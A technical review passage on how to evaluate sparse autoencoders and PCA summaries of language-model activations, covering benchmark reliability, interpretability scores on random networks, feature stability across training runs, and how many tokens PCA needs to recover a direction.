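A fair comparison has to be made in the original space. Because of the pre-image problem, this requires an extra step, such as training a regression to predict the activation from the r factor values. The explained-variance formula then applies as usual, but a poor score may be due to the regression. The next-token test has the same problem, but tests that need only the factor values, such as predicting a label from them, avoid it.

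### Sentence embeddings

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2024), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Pretrained Sentence Embeddings*, ran tests of this kind on vectors that represent whole sentences. They compressed vectors from six language models with linear PCA, kernel PCA, truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), random projections and an autoencoder with one hidden layer. The three tasks were matching human ratings of how similar two sentences are, sorting questions into six types, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

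Linear PCA was the most reliable method. It removed about half of the dimensions and lowered task performance by no more than about 1%. Kernel PCA did about as well on the similarity and question tasks with one model, SimCSE, but poorly on the question and inference tasks with another, MPNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute its problems partly to noise in the embeddings, which they say gave the kernel matrix negative eigenvalues. Noise alone can't make eigenvalues negative if the kernel is valid, so the kernel or the numerical method is a more likely cause.

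Kernel PCA was also slow to fit. For reducing vectors from 768 to 300 dimensions, fitting took 38 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for linear PCA and 101 seconds for the autoencoder.

On the similarity task, SimCSE vectors compressed to more than 150 dimensions did better than the originals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because PCA removes noise. Subtracting the mean, which is part of PCA, may be just as important, because the task compares the angles between vectors, and these depend on where the origin is. Truncated SVD is much like PCA but normally skips this step, and it did worse than PCA on this task for SimCSE and MPNet, the two models whose scores PCA improved. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with reducing the number of dimensions.

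### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures, most of which test something other than reconstruction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later checked how repeatable the scores are. He ran the tests five times with different seeds on one published SAE with about 65,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

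| Test | Task | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets | Predict a label, such as a person's profession, from one SAE feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets | The same, with more varied labels | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a city or person without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | Predict from a description when a feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
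| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Remove gender from a classifier of professions | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Damage the classifier for one class but not the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing results depend on the baseline used for comparison. Karvonen and colleagues found that all the SAEs they tested did clearly better than a single raw activation dimension, which scores 0.65 at this layer. This baseline is easy to beat, since individual axes often mean little. The researchers also found that the SAEs' advantage over principal components grew considerably as the number of features or components went from one to five.

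The test with 113 data sets is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Chanin's summary of that study, however, ordinary logistic regression on the whole activation beat classifiers built on SAE features, including when training data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. An SAE does seem to concentrate information in fewer variables, but an analyst who only wants to predict a label has little reason to use one.

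SAEBench includes PCA in its charts but keeps all the components, so reconstruction is perfect and every component is active on every token. The charts therefore don't show how well PCA would reconstruct the activations with only a few components.

In RAVEL, researchers might replace some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87, compared with the 0.706 that Chanin measured for the published SAE.

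Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did better on several tests of how cleanly features separate concepts. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction, but they made this separation worse for most types of SAE. One cause may be feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for pigs, its mammal feature can stay inactive when the input is about pigs. This makes the code sparser without necessarily worsening reconstruction, but the name "mammal" is then misleading because the feature leaves out pigs.

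Chanin's audit weakens part of this evidence. When set to remove 500 features, two of the tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did well, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, gave SAEs lower scores as they trained for longer. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal with 10 features also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing did better. Its single-feature scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 with the dictionary's true quality.

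Squared reconstruction error distinguished SAEs more consistently than any of the tests did. But the artificial data with 71% explained variance showed that a consistent measurement can still fail to measure the right thing.

### Interpretability scores for random networks

To score interpretability automatically, one language model writes a description of an SAE feature, and a judge uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the score is the share of correct predictions, which depends on the mix of texts. SAEBench uses ten random texts and four that activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues use equal numbers of both, so the same judge would score 0.5. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable.

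Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores show that a network has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, and a judge then had to tell correctly marked examples of each feature from incorrectly marked ones.

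For the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also similar for trained and random networks in many settings. In a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random input vector, the interpretability scores fell to near chance.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way, so an SAE can find features for individual words, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in random networks features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

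Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on Pythia-1B. Interpretability was only slightly higher for the trained network than for the random one, but sparse probing clearly separated them. Even so, a classifier given all the raw activations reached 84% accuracy on the random network and 94% on the trained one. Much of what a probe finds may therefore come from the words in the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

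Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they started with random feature directions and let training change each one only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. Fully trained SAEs scored barely higher than these restricted ones on most tests, with 0.85 against 0.79 for explained variance, 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability, and 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing. On RAVEL they scored lower, with 0.72 against 0.73.

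Even with this restriction, though, these SAEs could learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and RAVEL to between 0.57 and 0.62, so those two tests do detect learning. Sparse probing scored 0.70 with and without fixed directions in one comparison, which makes sense because the probe uses only how active each feature is, and the part of the SAE that determines this was still trained.

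### What the reconstruction leaves out

There is little direct evidence about what the remainder, x − x̂, contains. For the two classifier tests, Karvonen and colleagues calculate the remainder before editing any features and add it back afterwards, so only the edit changes the activation. In RAVEL, adding it back made the results worse, often lowering the score by about 0.02, so they left it out. Perhaps the remainder still contained information about the original city, which would work against the edit. The experiments on artificial data suggest that rare features also end up in the remainder.

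An analyst can check whether the summary preserves a particular concept by training a classifier on the remainders alone. If the classifier recognises the concept in new texts, the summary has lost some of the information about it, even if the explained variance is high.

### Compression, monitoring and explanation

For compression, the best measure is how well the system using the compressed data performs at a given storage size. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) studies a language model that looks up similar passages in a 200-gigabyte store of 103 million vectors. Reducing the vectors from 1,024 to 512 dimensions with linear PCA made the system 3.6 times as fast and improved its perplexity from 16.65 to 16.40. Below 256 dimensions the perplexity became much worse, and below 128 the store no longer helped.

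PCA probably didn't improve the vectors themselves. The system searched a coarsely rounded copy of them, and exact distances with all 1,024 dimensions gave a perplexity of 16.12. The rounding may have degraded the shorter vectors less. Explained variance alone would not have shown this effect or the point at which the store stopped being useful.

For monitoring, reconstruction quality should be judged by how many of the relevant cases a detector finds at an acceptable false alarm rate, preferably on data from a new source. Average loss can hide large errors on rare tokens. If a reconstruction raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by only 0.0005, even if those are the tokens the monitor is meant to catch. Better reconstruction can also make a detector worse. Linear PCA with all p components reconstructs every activation perfectly, so its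 reconstruction error is always zero and can't be used to identify unusual activations. A detector that uses factor values as inputs should at least beat logistic regression on the raw activations.

Summaries are hardest to test when they are used for explanation, because their factors have to correspond to something the model uses. Editing tests such as RAVEL come closest to checking this, provided that researchers also run them on SAEs with random parts. The factors should also reappear when someone refits the summary, and the method with the highest explained variance isn't always the most stable.

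## Do the same factors appear when the summary is fitted again?

Fitting a summary again can change the random starting point, the order of the training data, or the data themselves. Only a change in the data affects linear PCA, but all three can affect a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Most studies of SAE stability change only the seed, so they provide a lot of evidence about the starting point and much less about the data.

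### Matching features between runs

Two SAEs can learn identical features but list them in a different order, so entry 500 in one dictionary may not correspond to entry 500 in the other. Researchers instead compare the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature is usually said to have a match in another run if its cosine similarity with at least one feature there is 0.7 or higher.

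Such a match hardly ever occurs by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.14 to it. But a similarity of 0.7 is still a loose match. It corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, so one feature accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length, and two features that both match a third can be perpendicular to each other.

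On the circle of weekdays, this rule can miss a difference between two runs. Suppose one SAE has seven features pointing at the seven days, and another has seven pointing halfway between neighbouring days. Each feature is then 25.7 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.90. The rule would count all seven as matched, although the two runs divide the circle at different points.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They pair the features of two dictionaries one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the total similarity. They do this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights, and call a feature shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

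With more runs, we can also measure how often each feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, pick one run as the anchor. The reappearance rate of each feature in that run is the share of the other runs that contain a match. They call a feature stable if this rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They compare only decoder directions and let several features match the same one. Forcing a one-to-one pairing hardly changed which features had a match.

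Some studies report an average similarity instead of the share of features that recur. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a score of this kind and reach 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That score could come from every feature having a similarity of 0.80, or from 80% of features recurring exactly and the rest having no counterpart at all, so it doesn't show that 80% of the features recur.

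### Comparing subspaces

Matching individual features can make two runs look more different than they are, because the runs can find the same subspace but rotate its axes differently. To compare the subspaces themselves, let the columns of two p × r matrices, A and B, be orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. The singular values of A'B are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. If all r cosines are 1, the subspaces are identical.

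In the earlier example of a coding factor and a reading factor, rotating both by 45 degrees within their plane gives each new factor a similarity of 0.71 with each old one (ignoring signs), but both principal angles are zero because the plane is unchanged. The four contrasts between the five benchmarks also span nearly the same subspace in every fit, since it contains every direction perpendicular to the average score.

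Large subspaces overlap by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline. The average squared cosine between two random r-dimensional subspaces of a p-dimensional space is r/p, which is about 0.007 for 5 directions out of 768 and 0.59 for 450.

### How many features recur?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

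They then added seven more seeds for Pythia and found that about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only about 1% would have no counterpart after eight comparisons. So some features are much more reproducible than others, and a modest number of extra runs won't find them all.

The features that did not recur were often easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87), but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of about 0.10. A researcher who found this feature in a single run would have no reason to suspect that it would be absent from a run with another seed.

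Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences in more detail by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. A feature counted as stable if it recurred in at least 91 of its 95 comparisons, and unstable if it recurred in at most 4. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, which implies that the remaining 38% of features recur in roughly 60% of runs on average.

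These percentages can vary within the same model. In a broader comparison by the same researchers, the same layer and dictionary size gave 45% stable and 8% unstable. The unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, and was below 5% at all three layers of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%, although larger dictionaries lowered it in some other settings.

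Longer training reduces instability, but with diminishing returns. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share on GPT-2 fell and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising, but more and more slowly.

### Stability and explained variance

The type of SAE matters a good deal. On layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features throughout, Gerasimov and colleagues obtained these results:

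| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
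| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations less well than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. Within each type, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but reduces the share of features that are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active features leaves fewer equally good solutions that training runs with different seeds could reach.

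The trade-off isn't strict, though. TopK with 80 active features per token and JumpReLU with 93 both explain 90.2% of the variance, but JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features. An analyst who cares about individual features might reasonably prefer JumpReLU if the extra active features are acceptable.

Changing the training objective can also make features more stable while worsening reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in low-variance directions, fewer features were unstable, but explained variance fell substantially. Without the extra weight, errors in those directions add little to the loss, so training does less to determine which features are learned there.

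### What the unstable features contribute

Unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still reduced explained variance much more and harmed the model's next-token predictions more.

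Stable and unstable features also have different descriptions. Among well-described features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. Typical examples are words starting with "Tor" for the unstable group and the phrase "so as to" for the stable group. In a small test with 100 descriptions, GPT-5 identified the feature's group correctly 88% of the time.

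This doesn't make unstable features safe to ignore, since a rare feature that a monitor depends on could easily be among them.

Stability seems to indicate whether there is anything to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many features still got high interpretability scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, but the share of stable features collapsed at a wide range of matching thresholds. A few extra runs therefore give an analyst a check that interpretability scores don't provide.

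### Are unstable features rotations of each other?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features arise because different runs describe the same region of activation space with different axes, rather than because the features are missing from the other runs. They projected the unstable features of one run onto the leading directions spanned by the unstable features of another. These directions captured nearly as much of the projected features as the first run's own leading directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked about as well on another.

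However, the region is quite large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features spread over, was roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% for equally large groups of stable features. Subspaces of even 450 dimensions overlap heavily by chance, so the agreement is informative mainly where a few leading directions already capture a lot.

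To show that rotation could produce the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty could point anywhere, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of the 100 directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general directions in nearly every run, but the features corresponding to the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%. The subspaces that these features spanned in different runs still overlapped clearly more than expected by chance.

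Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation even here. If four features are evenly spaced in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is a similarity of at least 0.707. Two SAEs that each had four such features would therefore match perfectly under the 0.7 rule, however they were rotated. A rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or that some runs put very few features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as a possible mechanism and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real network.

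### Crowded features

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to identify stable features without training many SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. They found that 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256.

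The collapse at k = 256 is partly due to dead features, which are never active. They made up 69% of the dictionary, but even among the features active often enough to analyse, only about 16% were stable. Activations at this layer have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 allows one active feature for every two dimensions. With so many features available for each token, an activation may have a huge number of nearly equivalent reconstructions.

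We can't directly compare the 64% with the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. Both studies used k = 64 and the 0.7 rule, but the GPT-2 study used a stricter test of stability. With three seeds, a feature counts as stable if it recurs in both of the other runs. A feature that recurs 80% of the time passes this test with probability 0.8² = 0.64, but it has almost no chance of recurring in 91 of 95 runs, as the GPT-2 test requires. If we applied the three-seed test to the GPT-2 features, the 38% in the middle would pass more than a third of the time, which would raise the stable share from 52% to about 65%. The two results may therefore be much closer than they look, although the models and dictionary sizes also differ.

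Lim and colleagues then tried to predict stability from six statistics of a single run, including how often a feature is active, how strongly it activates, and how much the reconstruction error grows without it. They measured success by the probability that the prediction ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one; guessing would score 50%. All six statistics reached 87% at k = 64, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

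Crowding was the best single predictor, with 82% accuracy. It is the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to recur than isolated ones. Accuracy fell by only three points when crowding was left out, so the other statistics overlap with it a good deal.

A prediction rule fitted to Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one fitted directly to Pythia-410M (82% against 83% accuracy). On GPT-2 it reached 77% after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but it did worse than guessing without this step. The test left out rarely active features and those that recurred in only one of the other two runs. These are presumably the hardest to classify, so accuracy over a whole dictionary would probably be lower.

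The crowding result seems to contradict the rotation account. If many features share a small region, runs with different seeds could settle on different axes there, so crowded features should be the unstable ones, as Lim and colleagues had expected. The weekday example suggests a less interesting explanation for the result. In a crowded region, the other run is likely to have some feature within 45 degrees, even if it represents something else.

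They checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between a stable feature's activity and its match's was 0.90, while the next most similar feature in the other run had a correlation of at most about 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore seem genuine.

Both accounts can still be right, because crowding depends on ten neighbours, while effective dimension depends on how a whole group of features spreads out. Thousands of unstable features could lie in the same 450 dimensions without any of them being close together, and stable features could form tight clusters scattered over all 768. The weekday features would form such a cluster if every run cut the circle at the same seven points. The crowding result does rule out using isolation as a sign that a feature is real.

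### Refitting on different documents

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their runs on the same data in the same order. Their results therefore show how much an SAE depends on its starting point, but not whether another collection of texts would give the same features. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the shared order probably makes their runs easier to match.

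A test of the data sample could work as follows.

1. Split the documents at random into two halves. Splitting by token would put neighbouring words from the same text in both halves and make them too similar.
2. Train SAEs on each half with two different seeds, which gives four dictionaries.
3. Compare the pairs that differ only in their seed, the pairs that differ only in their documents, and the pairs that differ in both.
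4. Repeat with other splits to see how much the results vary.

The pairs that differ in both seed and documents come closest to showing what another research team would find. If they agree much less than the pairs that differ only in seed, the choice of documents affects the factors beyond the effect of the seed.

Instead of splitting, an analyst can use the bootstrap, which draws documents with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Two such samples have about 40% of the original documents in common, so they agree more than two fresh collections would. For linear PCA, one fit per sample is enough. The principal angles then show whether the subspace is stable, and the similarities between components show whether the individual axes are.

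Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to such a test in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on random selections of 1%, 5% and 10% of 500 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared each with an SAE trained on all of them. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

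| Activations used | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner than the features did. For one ReLU SAE, the loss-recovered score was 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with all 500 million. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the features have converged.

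Agreement on a partner is weak evidence by itself that two features are the same. In one low-similarity pair, the feature from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sample. The selections come from the same stream as the reference run, so they don't represent different collections of documents. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once, but these can't both be true if the batch size was constant. If the small runs took fewer steps, some of the improvement may be due to longer training.

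The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. Two of the three feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. A shared start could explain why so many features had the same partner despite low similarity. It would also make the low shares in the last table more worrying, since different seeds would probably reduce them further.

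More data can't always make a refit recover the same factors. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it approaches the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features is best. When several rotations fit equally well, the second assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

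### Pooling features from several runs

Some features recur in nearly every run, so one remedy is to train several SAEs and keep those features. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the dictionaries of independent runs, removed any feature whose similarity to one already in the pool was 0.7 or more, and kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. They then trained the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

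The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, and a modest number of source runs was enough to exclude most unstable features. On SAEBench, interpretability rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.67, while the two classifier-editing scores fell slightly. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained from scratch for the same short time.

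The extra training also made some of the selected features less reproducible, probably because less stable directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the reappearance rates from the same runs that supplied the features, which makes the selected features look somewhat more reproducible than they are, especially with few runs. A stricter test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

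Ensembles combine whole SAEs instead of selecting features. Gerasimov and colleagues describe work by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), who either join independently trained dictionaries (bagging) or train SAEs in sequence, with each new one normally learning to reconstruct what the earlier ones left out (boosting). Joining dictionaries keeps all the unstable features and adds many duplicates. Eight SAEs with 16,384 features each would give the analyst 131,072 features to interpret.

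### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to obtain stable features from a single run by tying them to the data. Each feature direction has to be a weighted average of the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows each direction to deviate slightly from such an average.

On the image model DINOv2, factors matched between runs had an average similarity of 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for TopK. Both explained about 89% of the variance. Fel and colleagues also report that ordinary SAEs are similarly unstable when 5% or 10% of the training data changes.

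Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation for this stability. Every run starts each feature at one of the same cluster centres, so the two dictionaries are identical before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres. The distances in the table are 1 minus the average matched similarity, so lower values mean closer agreement.

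| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one on both models. When both types had random starts, the distance between archetypal runs on Pythia fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary runs fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint seems to slow convergence between runs. The original comparison is therefore no longer good evidence for archetypal SAEs, though they could still do better elsewhere, since these experiments used default settings, one layer of a small language model and images from a single category.

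Using the same initialisation helps others reproduce a dictionary, but the resulting agreement is not evidence about the model's activations. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers told them that every SAE in the collection had the same seed, which may explain some of the similarity other researchers had found between features at different layers.

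Brzozowski and Chung also point out that cosine similarity can mislead when features lie close to a large mean activation. Suppose the mean has length 3, and two features each consist of the mean plus a part of length 1, with these parts perpendicular to the mean and to each other. The features' similarity is 9/10 = 0.9, so they would easily count as a match. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between cluster centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean activation and 0.002 afterwards.

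### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training objective. For TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that recurred under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule from less than 2% to about 35%. Among features with usable descriptions, the success rate for steering the model's output rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

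However, about 90% of the features died. At k = 40, the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384 alive. The number of shared features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600, and most of the increase in the percentage comes from having fewer live features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with a smaller dictionary would have learned much the same features, but they did not test this.

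Their baseline is also surprisingly unstable, given that Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at the same layer of the same model. The stricter matching rule explains part of the difference, but even when only decoder directions were compared, fewer than 10% of the unpenalised features had a match. Shorter training may be a cause. Among the features Lim and colleagues could classify in their SAEs, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Anyone testing a remedy should therefore first check that the ordinary SAE has finished training.

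## How many observations does a reliable summary need?

A summary fitted to too few observations partly describes their random noise, which differs in every sample. The number needed depends on the method. There are precise formulas for linear PCA in a simple setting, only loose guarantees for kernel PCA, and very little theory for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nearly all of these results assume that observations are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not.

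### When linear PCA finds a direction

The usual setting is the spiked covariance model, which *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits to the statistician Iain Johnstone. In its simplest form, the data have noise of variance 1 in every direction, and a single direction has extra variance s on top of that. PCA should return this direction as its leading component. If n and p are both large and their ratio is g = p/n, it can do so only when

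s > √g.

Above this threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is close to

(1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s).

Below it, the squared cosine is close to zero, so the leading component has nothing to do with the true direction.

The threshold exists because a small sample always contains some direction in which the noise happens to vary a lot, and a real direction must have a larger sample eigenvalue to be distinguishable from it. For pure noise, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches (1 + √g)². With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 activation dimensions, this is 9.1, although the true variance is 1 in every direction.

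Here is what happens with 4,096 dimensions and s = 4, so that the true variance along the direction is 5:

| Tokens | Threshold for s | Variance of the leading component in the sample | Squared cosine with the true direction | Variance of the same component on new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.53 | 30.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 10.1 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 5.5 | 0.88 | 4.5 |
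| 100,000 | 0.20 | 5.05 | 0.99 | 4.95 |

With 1,000 tokens, PCA detects the direction, but its estimate is off by 53 degrees. With 100,000 tokens, the error is about 6 degrees. The table also suggests that an analyst can check for too few tokens without knowing the true direction, by comparing the leading component's variance in the sample with its variance on new tokens. When there are too few, the variance is much higher in the sample.

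Passing the threshold takes at least p/s² tokens. That is 256 when s = 4 but about 410,000 when s = 0.1, because halving s quadruples the requirement. A million tokens are enough to detect any direction with s above 0.064. As p/n goes to zero, every direction with a fixed s > 0 eventually passes the threshold.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered the threshold for complex-valued normal data with at least as many observations as variables. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, worked out how the largest eigenvalue varies near the threshold for real-valued data. The formula for the angle comes from Paul (2007), who assumed normal data with fewer variables than observations. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked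 covariance models*, collect proofs that need neither assumption, so the formula also covers the rows of the table with fewer tokens than dimensions.

PCA can also confuse two real directions with each other. If their variances are a and b, Johnstone and Yang's results imply that this mixing adds about

ab / (n(a − b)²)

to the squared sine of the angle, for normal data with p/n small. With variances of 5 and 4.5, about 9,000 tokens reduce this part of the error to a sine of 0.1, or 6 degrees. With variances of 5 and 4.95, it takes 990,000. The plane that contains both directions is much easier to find than either axis, so an analyst who needs only the subspace can manage with far fewer tokens.

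The noise in real activations varies by direction, and a few high-variance dimensions can dominate the leading components, so the token counts above are best treated as a rough minimum.

### Factors that affect many variables

A factor's strength s depends on how many variables it affects. Suppose the factor has a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.1 on each variable it affects. If it affects 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, s = 400 × 0.1² = 4, and 1,000 tokens give the squared cosine of 0.37 in the table. If it affects all 4,096, s is 41 and the squared cosine rises to 0.91. Adding more variables that the factor affects increases s further. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) proves that when the leading eigenvalues grow without limit in this way, PCA recovers well-separated directions up to their sign.

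The standard theory of large factor models builds on this. Kutateladze restates the conditions that Jushan Bai and Serena Ng introduced in 2002. The two most important are:

- Each factor must affect many variables. Formally, the average squared loading must not shrink to zero as variables are added.
- The errors may be only weakly correlated. Adding up the absolute covariances of one variable's error with all the others must give a total that, on average, stays bounded as the number of variables grows.

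The second condition allows errors to be correlated within small groups of benchmarks, for example because two of them use the same question format. It doesn't allow a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors, because the total would grow from about 20 for 100 standardised errors to about 200 for 1,000. The shared part of the errors would then be another factor.

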